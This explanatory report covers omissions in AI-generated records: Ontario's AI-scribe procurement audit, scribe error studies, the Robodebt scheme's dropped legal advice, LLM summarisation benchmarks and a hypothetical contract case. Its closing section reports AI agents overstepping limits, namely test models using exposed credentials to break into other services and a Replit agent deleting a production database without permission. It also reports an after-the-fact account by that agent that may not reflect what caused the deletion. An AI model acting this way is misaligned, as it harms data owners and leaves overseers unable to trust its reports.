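The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the province chose the scribes it recommends to doctors. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, sent every vendor the same two simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then judged the resulting notes.

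All 20 of the products that Supply Ontario approved had made at least one type of error:

- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses found" that nobody had discussed.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

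These errors had little effect on a vendor's bid. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Approval required 371 points in total but set no minimum for any category, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

The products may have been worse than the test suggests. Vendors generated their notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario notes that a vendor could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy more weight, saying that its mandatory entry requirements also covered accuracy.

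OntarioMD, one of the two health bodies, had issued guidance telling doctors to review each note, but the products did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario promised to look into whether this is feasible. Like the police officer's signature on a Draft One report, a confirmation would not show that the doctor had read the note. Logging how long the draft was open before the doctor signed would be at least as informative, and harder to get around with one click.

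### Memory, human notes and transcripts as yardsticks

Counting omissions requires something to compare the note with. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used the doctor's own memory. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 volunteer doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and assessed 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. In a short survey, they reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included when writing without AI.

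Omissions were the most common error, appearing in 64 of the 356 drafts (18%). The scribe invented information in 41 drafts (11.5%) and wrongly included or misattributed something that was said in 33 (9.3%). The doctors rated 45 of the 64 omissions 1 or 2 out of 5 for severity. They rated seven 4 or 5, including the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed and of a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The 18% is probably an undercount, because doctors could not report a missing fact that they had also forgotten.

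In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. A doctor may rightly leave a good draft alone, and 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problem, so these figures don't prove carelessness. But the editing data can't show whether a doctor who left a draft alone had read it before signing.

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, compared notes by AI scribes with notes by clinicians. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), Ashok Reddy and other researchers gave audio of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness,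 without knowing who or what had written them.

The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The widest gap, reported by epocrates, a medical reference service, was for a back pain visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI tools 20.3. Some of the other recordings were also difficult, since two visits included accented speech and in one both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the tools struggled most with noise and masks, which suggests that much of the loss happened before a language model had any text to summarise.

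The comparison probably overstates how well humans do in practice, because these note-takers had only to listen and write, whereas a doctor in a clinic takes notes while examining and talking to a patient. The rating scale has also proved unreliable before. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. But random disagreement would not favour the human notes in every visit, so the finding that human notes scored higher seems sound.

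Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts. They ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model then searched each note twelve times. It looked for a different known kind of failure, such as omissions or wrong doses, in each of the first eleven searches, and for anything else in the last. The searches turned up 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to pursue.

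Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript for each possible error, with instructions to reject the error if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, but several often describe the same mistake, so the researchers put the number of distinct errors at about 265. At least one finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The scribes had no patient records, which might have prevented the invented identities and dates. Excluding those errors, the share of notes with a finding falls to 24.8%.

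The models rejected a suspected omission if the fact was unimportant, did not belong in that kind of note, or appeared elsewhere in the note. They upheld only 78 of the 1,284 candidates from the omission search (6.1%), compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. The open-ended search found more omissions, bringing the final total to 143, in 15.4% of notes.

The researchers worried that this procedure might be hiding real omissions, so they had a model re-examine 40 of the rejections. About two thirds were judgements about importance or relevance, and another quarter were made because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Three looked like mistakes. A physician on the research team reviewed ten of the 40, felt able to judge eight, and found no mistakes among those eight.

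The rule that a fact counts as recorded if it appears elsewhere in the note is debatable. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in a paragraph on family history but leaves it off the allergy list. The allergy counts as recorded, but a doctor who checks only the list before prescribing will not see it.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared

The Ontario tests produced 40 notes, two from each of 20 products, and the rate of incomplete information depends on how those notes are counted. The auditor's chart gives six of 20 products, or 30%, counting only those that fell short in both tests. News coverage used 17 of 20, or 85%, counting any product that fell short at least once. Counting notes instead of products gives 23 of 40, or 58%, because 11 products failed one test and six failed both.

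The studies also differ in what they compared the notes with and who did the judging.

| Study | Compared with | Judged by | Result for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario procurement tests | Two simulated consultations | Medical professionals | 17 of 20 products missed mental health details at least once |
| California pilot | The doctor's memory of the visit | The same doctor | 18% of notes |
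| Veterans comparison | Clinicians' notes from the same audio | 30 blinded raters | Quality scores, not an error count |
| Census of three scribes | Full transcript | AI models, with samples checked by two clinicians | 15.4% of notes |

The 18% and 15.4% figures don't necessarily confirm each other. Both are percentages of notes, but the first comes from doctors' recollections of real visits and the second from AI models' deliberately strict reading of transcripts, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

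Fox and colleagues measured how much the reviewer's instructions matter. For 115 of their notes, with 1,295 possible errors, they gave one of the same models the same evidence but a gentler instruction, which was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of possible errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the full strict procedure, 27.8% of notes had at least one error, compared with 96.5% under the gentler one.

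Clinicians seem to favour the less strict standard. Two clinicians independently reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. They also accepted 32 of the 33 surviving findings they saw, so they may simply tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

A hospital therefore cannot use these figures to rank products or to predict its own error rate. However, audits using very different methods have found omissions. In the other audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their own.

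### Testing, harm and the human baseline

Ontario's government disputed the auditor's conclusions. In a Canadian Press story carried by CJME, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors had arisen only in testing, not in use with doctors. Shelley Spence, the auditor general, replied that scribes were in use and that she had asked her own doctor to check the transcript of her visit. Crawford is right that no patient's care depended on the test notes, but the tests are meant to predict how the products will behave in a clinic, and the province approved these products after seeing the results.

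Falk's better objection was that the tests dated from 2024 and newer products are more accurate, which may well be true. But Fox and colleagues still found missing allergies and diagnoses in notes they collected between June and August 2026. Their method differs too much from Ontario's for a comparison to show how much the technology has improved.

Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that officials said they knew of no patient harm linked to the use of scribes by roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians. This is some evidence against frequent and obvious harm, but it is weak evidence about omissions, because someone would have to notice the harm, trace it to a gap in a note, and suspect the scribe before reporting it. If a symptom is left out of the note and a diagnosis comes late, the case may look like any other late diagnosis.

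In the California pilot, 94.7% of the assessed notes had no significant error, defined as one with a severity of 4 or 5. Taylor's examples of level 3 errors, which did not count as significant, include a note that wrongly listed a patient as taking methadone and another that left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living. Most drafts were good, and two thirds had no reported fault.

Human notes also leave things out. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, one written by the clinician and one by AI. The AI notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, which includes freedom from omissions, and the clinicians' notes scored 3.94. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate, scoring 4.83 to the AI's 4.67. Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, and the result conflicts with the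 veterans study, but it is a reason not to assume that the doctor's own note would have been complete. The census had no human notes for comparison, so it cannot show that AI scribes' notes are worse than clinicians' notes.

Scribes also have benefits. About 80% of clinicians in an evaluation of Canada's national programme reported a significant reduction in mental load, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. Estimates of the time saved vary more. Crawford spoke of five to seven hours a week, while Glauser cites a study of five American medical centres that found a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of patient care, or about 80 minutes over 40 hours.

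Falk, the minister and the doctors whom Glauser interviewed all relied on the doctor's review to catch the scribe's errors. Regulators also rely on this review. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues explain that this classification depends on the review. But automation bias can weaken a doctor's review, as it can a police officer's.

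### How a signed error spreads

Once a doctor signs the draft, it becomes a source for other documents. A referral letter may summarise the note, a later note may copy it, and billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may draw on it. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who mentions breathlessness. If the scribe leaves it out and the doctor signs, the next clinician may not know the patient raised it. A wrong dose can also pass into the next medication list.

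Copying can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. A specialist who finds no mention of breathlessness in the clinic note, the referral letter and an AI summary of the chart has three documents that appear to agree, though all of them depend on one faulty draft. Correcting the original note leaves the copies wrong unless someone knows where they went and corrects them too.

This problem is older than AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite 2010 research that found duplication rates of 54% to 78% across successive notes in hospital records. Sorin and Klang argue that scribes add another way for errors to enter this chain of notes, but they give no figure for how often this happens. They call for studies that follow an error from the visit through the signed note to later referrals, orders and summaries. Such studies would need a reliable account of what people said at the visit.

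### Whether to keep the recording

There may be no surviving recording of the consultation. CPSO, which regulates Ontario's doctors, describes scribes as tools that capture and summarise consultations and "in some cases" record them. If a scribe does make a recording, the clinic or the vendor may delete it once the doctor has signed the note.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compares AI drafts with final notes, which is possible only if the clinic keeps the drafts. A reviewer who has the transcript can also find facts that the language model dropped, such as the gastroenteritis diagnosis. But the transcript may be wrong too. If the software had misheard Haque's patient, the transcript and the note would both record that the patient did not drink, and only the audio would show the error.

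The privacy case for deletion is strong. A consultation can include family secrets, remarks about other people and details the doctor would never put in a note, all in the patient's own voice. In September 2024 an Ontario hospital suffered a breach when an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Prompt deletion would not have stopped the tool from sending those notes, but it does limit what a later breach can expose. The Auditor General of Ontario also found that evaluators had accepted vendors' word that they stored data in Canada, so a clinic may not be sure where a retained recording is stored.

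Patients may also speak less freely, or refuse the scribe, if they know that a recording will be kept for years. About one in 20 patients already refuse at the clinic of Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, whom Glauser interviewed. Some patients may find it hard to refuse. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient for asking not to have a scribe.

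Canada has no overall national framework for the security of scribe data, Ogunyemi told Glauser. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, reports that a proposed federal AI law failed to pass in the previous Parliament, which leaves clinics to apply general privacy law, health privacy laws and various guidelines. How long audio and transcripts are kept therefore depends a good deal on the clinic's own policy and its contract with the vendor.

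The duties that guidance does impose are hard to reconcile with deleting everything except the signed note. CMPA, which advises and defends Canadian doctors in legal matters, tells them to review scribe notes and warns that a patient injured by an unreviewed error may complain or sue. It adds that vendors' terms often make the doctor responsible for the note. In such a case, a recording might help a doctor who had checked the note properly but harm the defence of one who had not. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their clinical documentation continually. An organisation that keeps only signed notes can check whether they are consistent and well organised, but it has little means of checking whether they are complete.

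A reasonable compromise would be to delete most recordings after a short period and keep a random sample, with patients' consent, for audit. A sample of about 350 visits would measure an omission rate of 18% to within roughly four percentage points. The sample need not identify anyone, since Fox and colleagues' method works on anonymised text if the clinic replaces names in the same way in the transcript and the note. However, the method sends every transcript to two AI companies, which creates new copies of the data that deletion was meant to limit.

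A hospital could learn from sampling how often its scribe omits things, but sampling would seldom help an individual patient, whose recording would probably be deleted before anyone noticed the harm. A clinic could keep recordings longer for visits where an omission would be most dangerous, such as those for chest pain. It should identify these visits from the reason the patient gave when booking, because the scribe might have left the chest pain out of the note.

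## Omitted legal qualifications: Robodebt, and how often AI drops clauses

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It used no modern AI. A computer applied a fixed rule to tax records, and the government demanded money from people based on the results, which were often wrong. Before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that the rule might not comply with the law, but officials left this warning out of the proposal that ministers approved. A lawyer who relies on an AI summary of a contract runs a similar risk, because a summary can be fluent and accurate in every line and still omit a crucial qualification.

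The Department of Human Services paid benefits and pursued overpayments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and legislation. A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax data showed income for the whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The rule assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 on benefits. This looks like undeclared income, and Human Services would demand repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

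Most of what is known about Robodebt comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services had seldom used averaging before the scheme, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that it would give a reliable answer. Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand.

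The new measure was attractive because it could cover many more people. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, quotes an internal email from November 2014. Tax data had flagged 260,000 people for a single year, but the department could review only about 30,000 of them by the usual method, which involved checking with the employer or the recipient. A senior manager, Mark Withnell, thought the new measure could save close to A$1 billion over four years.

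### How the legal warning disappeared

In October 2014 Human Services officials described the idea to their counterparts at Social Services in informal meetings, without an agenda or minutes. Two of the Social Services officials later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had reacted badly to it, one finding it laughable and the other wanting to swear. Neither said this to Human Services, whose officials probably left thinking the concept was acceptable.

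On 7 November a Social Services policy official advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. Another official wrote that they would take the idea "off the table" and inform Human Services once the lawyers had confirmed the problem. The lawyers replied on 18 December in one cautious sentence that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but nobody told Human Services before Christmas.

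By then Human Services had drafted a budget proposal. The December draft referred openly to "income smoothing", another name for averaging, and acknowledged that it would require a change in departmental policy. On the attached checklist, the drafters answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted any of the department's lawyers.

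Social Services objected in January 2015, while Human Services was preparing a brief for Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services. Withnell rewrote the draft without its references to averaging and the need for legislation, and Social Services objected again. The brief that went to Morrison on 12 February did tell him that Social Services had advised that legislative change would be needed (James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* reproduces the sentence). But the Attorney-General's Department notes the Royal Commission's view that a reader could not readily see that averaging was the reason.

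Morrison authorised further work on 20 February. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that, a week later, Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging, deleted the reference to averaging, and added a statement that the government's way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission had attributed the deletion to a colleague, Jayson Ryman, who testified that he was following instructions from Withnell or another manager. A version history with user names might have shown who made the deletion.

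On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that approves spending, accepted the proposal. The final text included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

### What ministers could see

Committee members relied on even less information than the proposal contained. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that they worked from summaries written by the finance department and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals. They met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. A minister who had not followed the scheme's development could not learn from these papers that Social Services had advised against averaging, or that an earlier brief had called for new legislation.

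Two ministers had received some warning. *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in the Australian legal journal LSJ, reports that Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, received a brief on 16 January that identified a potential need for legislative change. The Royal Commission concluded that Payne was entitled to accept the later proposal's assurance. It also concluded that Morrison, who had signed the February brief, should have asked why Social Services appeared to have reversed its position, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

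The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, because Morrison was not a lawyer, departments often changed their positions while developing a proposal, and ministers treated the final version as a guarantee from the heads of both departments. It also thought that if Morrison had asked, he would probably have received a reassuring answer. By late March, two of the Social Services officials had come to accept that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort.

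This may well excuse Morrison, but it strengthens the case for putting the original advice in front of ministers. A minister who asks a question gets the current opinion of whoever answers. If the November and December advice had been in the papers, ministers could have read it regardless of what officials had since come to believe. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also reasons that other departments, particularly finance, must have understood that the savings depended on averaging. They may have understood this without knowing that government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality.

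### What the omission cost

Human Services began using averaging on a large scale in July 2015 and launched the online system a year later. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with social security law. The first internal advice to the same effect had come almost five years earlier.

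The Albanese government, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, said that more than 500,000 people were affected. The Attorney-General's Department records that a number of people died by suicide after alleged debts were raised against them. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives had identified the scheme as a factor.

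A class action led to a first settlement in 2020, worth more than A$1.8 billion according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The Attorney-General's Department describes it as interest and repayments of wrongfully raised debts, so much of the money had belonged to the recipients already. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, reports in *New robodebt class action settlement* that the Federal Court approved this agreement on 23 June 2026. The lawyers administering it expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They expect payments to people who chose an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

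### Which record would have exposed the omission

Most of the necessary records existed when ministers made their decision.

| Record | Position on 25 March 2015 | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the October 2014 meetings | Never taken | Probably little, because officials kept their objections to themselves |
| Advice of November and December 2014 | Held by Social Services, not in the ministers' papers | That averaging might well be unlawful |
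| Earlier drafts of the proposal | Held by Human Services | That someone had removed the reference to averaging |
| Brief of 12 February 2015 | Signed by Morrison | That Social Services had asked for new legislation |
| Reasons for Social Services' change of position | Apparently never written down | Whether any lawyer had agreed to it |

The earliest opportunity was 7 November 2014, when Social Services could have sent its policy advice to Human Services. That might not have stopped the proposal, since Human Services carried on after it heard the objections in January. The best opportunity was probably March 2015. Anyone who compared the February brief with the final proposal would have seen that the call for legislation was missing, and could have read in the attached advice why that mattered.

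The missing reasons took a lot of work to reconstruct. In July 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission ordered both departments to produce documents showing that Social Services had considered a warning about legislation unnecessary. The departments sent mostly duplicates of material the investigators already had. The investigators then examined 39 people in private hearings over 35 days, asking them to remember events from a decade earlier. A one-paragraph record written when the decision was made could have answered much of what they asked.

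After the launch, officials ignored or withheld several other records. The Attorney-General's Department describes a 2015 pilot in which about 60% of recipients did not respond to Human Services, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of Human Services, but according to an email, it was "not progressing" to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether someone had told her the bad news orally or kept it from her. Human Services also paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme but never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

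In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies, asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department sent the 2014 advice in a document with newer, more favourable advice and an explanation that the older advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false and that officials had deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown this. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding of corrupt conduct against Withnell over the 2015 drafting, and cleared the other four people, including Morrison.

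The Ombudsman therefore had the crucial advice but not the record of what the lawyers had been asked to consider. An audit trail needs to preserve both the advice and the inputs to it, or someone can later claim that the advice answered a different question.

The public had even less access. In response to a freedom of information request, Services Australia withheld the entire February 2015 brief, partly under an exemption for Cabinet documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended repealing that exemption. It also recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, as distinct from legislation to authorise the spending, and that departments attach any legal advice on this. The Commission wanted the checklist for these proposals to identify who gave the advice and which risk it addressed. It also wanted departments to finalise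 draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. In February 2026 officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals.

### How often language models drop qualifications

Withnell removed the reference to averaging on purpose, but a language model can remove a qualification simply by producing a shorter and more confident version of a text.

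Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens with research findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. A conclusion counted as broader if it dropped a limit on whom it covered, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

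One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, some of whom were taking certain other drugs. The drug had no effect on body mass index. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the time limit, which makes it sound more useful.

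Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion by this definition. The number was higher in most models' summaries, and usually higher still when the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Broad conclusions with a simple prompt | With an instruction to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
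| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Across the models, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be partly responsible for the models' general tendency to draw broad conclusions, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident ones to hedged ones. They did not test this. Reducing the randomness of the output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

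They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts were writing for other experts, so a press office might have drawn broad conclusions much more often than they did.

The percentages overstate how often a model loses something important. One published example of an error is a change from "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would call an omission. The error in the dulaglutide summary is more serious, since a doctor might prescribe the drug based on it. The study does not report how many of the broad conclusions were that serious.

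The models in the study are also old. The researchers tested the last of them in March 2025, and several companies have since replaced theirs more than once. Current models are likely better, but this isn't certain, because most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones. The finding that asking a model for accuracy may not produce it will probably stay relevant to lawyers for longer.

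### Whether a model can find what someone deleted

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the summary. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this task. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked each model to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

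The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct, and 100 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6, both in modes that let the model reason before answering. No model scored above 40 on code.

The same models were very good at spotting added text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5, compared with 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 on deleted lines. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

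The researchers suggest that the models miss deletions because attention, the mechanism that relates pieces of a text to one another, cannot relate anything to a line that is no longer there. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, performance rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. A drafter who deletes a clause seldom leaves a marker, and may renumber the clauses that follow.

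The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a long gap is easier to reconstruct than scattered single lines. This is discouraging for contract review, where a lawyer is often looking for one absent clause in a long agreement.

These scores are for models from the first half of 2025. Current models are far more capable, so 40 on code may no longer be the limit. However, the test of AI models that check medical notes showed that the weakness remained in 2026.

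Neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Fu and colleagues used contracts, so their figures don't measure how often AI tools drop contract clauses. A law firm could measure this for its own tool by taking a set of past contracts, deleting one important exception from half of them, and counting how often the tool reports the deletion and how often it wrongly reports one in the untouched half. The firm should also test summaries of the untouched contracts, because a tool that can find a deleted clause when asked may still leave the same clause out of a summary.

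### A liability cap that loses its exception

In a hypothetical case, a chain of dental clinics pays a software supplier $400,000 a year to store patient records. Clause 14.2 of the first draft contract caps the supplier's total liability at the previous twelve months' fees. Under clause 14.5, the cap does not apply to losses from a data breach. The clinics' lawyer asks an AI tool for a one-page summary, which correctly describes clause 14.2 in the line "The supplier's liability is capped at twelve months' fees."

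The software company returns a second draft without clause 14.5. The lawyer runs the tool again and gets the same line, which is now a complete account of the cap.

A year after the clinics sign the contract, thieves steal the patient records, and the clinics lose $3 million. They could claim the full amount under the first draft, provided they could prove the loss and the company could pay. They can claim $400,000 under the second draft and must bear the other $2.6 million. A lawyer who compared only the two summaries would have concluded that nothing had changed.

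The omission can do harm even if the clinics sign the first draft. The contract still protects them, but a lawyer who trusts the summary might advise them to settle a $3 million claim for $400,000. If the software company's managers relied on the same summary, they might buy far too little insurance.

### Three ways to check the summary

Many legal tools link each line of a summary to the passage that supports it. Here the lawyer clicks on the line about the cap, reads clause 14.2 and finds that they match. Linking works well for catching inventions and distortions, such as a summary that gives the cap as 24 months' fees, but a clause that the tool left out has no line to click on. The lawyer might still find clause 14.5 by reading further down the page, or by following a cross-reference if clause 14.2 begins "Subject to clause 14.5". However, the lawyer may not read on, the drafter may not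 have included a cross-reference, and an exception can just as easily be in a schedule 40 pages later.

In a reverse check, the reviewer goes through the source contract clause by clause and marks each one as covered by the summary or safe to leave out. At clause 14.5 of the first draft, the reviewer finds no matching line in the summary and has to decide whether the exception matters. The same check on the second draft doesn't reveal the deletion, because that draft has no clause 14.5. To find it, the lawyer would have to use the first draft as the source or run an ordinary text comparison between the drafts, which takes seconds and needs no AI.

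A clause checklist lists questions that a contract of this kind should settle, such as "Does the liability cap apply to data breaches?" The reviewer answers each question from the contract itself, then checks whether the summary gives the same answer. This reveals the problem in both drafts, but only because the checklist includes the question about data breaches.

| Check | First draft: the summary omits the exception | Second draft: the contract omits it |
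|---|---|---|
| Linking summary lines to the source | Missed | Missed |
| Reverse check from source to summary | Found | Missed, unless the source is the first draft |
| Clause checklist | Found, if the question is on the list | Found, if the question is on the list |

A reviewer can find an omission in a summary only by comparing the summary with something that contains the missing item. The reverse check compares it with the source, and the checklist compares it with a list of expected items. Links lead only to passages the summary already reflects, so adding more of them does not help reveal omissions.

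The reverse check takes the most work because the reviewer has to judge which omissions are material. A long agreement may have several hundred provisions, and most of them do not belong in a one-page summary. The studies of medical notes showed how much results can vary with the standard for materiality. The fact-by-fact method in the test of note-checkers was essentially an automated reverse check, and it missed most omissions. It might be sensible for software to list every clause the summary leaves out, and for a lawyer to read the ones about liability, payment, termination and data. Keeping the marked-up list would also give later reviewers a record of what someone chose to leave out.

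Checklists can fail too, as Robodebt showed. The form attached to the December 2014 draft correctly asked whether legislation was required, but the drafters answered "no" without citing any advice. If the form had required a link to the legal advice behind each answer, they would have had to find some or leave the box empty. The Royal Commission's recommendations come close to this by requiring departments to attach the advice and identify who gave it. Linking does help with checklist answers like this one, because the reviewer already knows which question needs a source.

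## AI agents acting in live systems: what their logs did and did not show

Unlike a contract summary, which does no harm until someone relies on it, an AI agent can do harm directly. It acts through software tools, often taking many actions in a row without anyone approving each one. It might delete a database or log in to another organisation's server before anyone has read any of its output. A reviewer then has to establish what the agent did, what it reported doing and what changed, and the three may not match.

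### Where the records of a run end up

Suppose a caseworker at the agency that refused the warehouse worker's claim asks an AI agent to merge duplicate records in the claims database. The agent merges the records of two different claimants who share a name and date of birth, and one of them stops receiving payments. The evidence of what happened is spread across several systems.

| Record | Where it usually is | What it can show |
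|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Chat or ticketing system | What the caseworker asked for |
| Model version and settings | The AI company's records or the agency's configuration files | Which system acted, and under what standing rules |
| Tool calls | The agent software's log | What the agent tried to do |
| Results | The agent software's log and the database's log | What reply each attempt received |
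| Approvals | An approval screen, a ticket or an email | Who allowed the action |
| Changes | The database and its backups | What is different now |

Different organisations may run these systems, keep their records for different periods and set their clocks differently. The agent's log shows that the agent sent a merge command and received the reply "success", but only the database shows whose bank details the merge kept. The database doesn't show that the caseworker had asked the agent to merge only duplicates. An approval log might show that she clicked "yes" to "merge 14 records", but not which records those were. The reviewer has to check these sources against one another, which auditors call reconciliation.

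It is often hard to tell which person was behind an action. Software usually logs in to a database through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If forty caseworkers use the agent, the database records every merge under the same account. The reviewer can try to match the time of the merge to a session in the agent's log, but this may fail if two caseworkers were using the agent in the same minute. The agency could avoid this by giving each session its own identity, or by attaching the caseworker's name and a session number to every command.

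When an agent uses somebody else's login, its actions appear in the log under that person's name. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, the models found publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter four accounts at four other services. Those services' logs would presumably have shown the account holders' names, not OpenAI's.

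OpenAI counted roughly 17,600 actions in the intrusion. But according to The Washington Post, Hugging Face's first public statement did not identify OpenAI as the source. Hugging Face may have known and chosen not to say, but a target's logs can record an intruder's actions in detail while containing very little evidence of who was responsible.

### Replit: a false account of what could be recovered

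In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with a coding agent made by Replit. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes Fast Company's report that the agent deleted a database of executive contacts after he had worked with it for nine days. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to a Register article in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

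When Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". Lemkin posted the messages online, and Tom's Hardware quoted them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. There is no confirmation that the agent panicked, and a model can generate a plausible explanation that does not reflect the actual cause.

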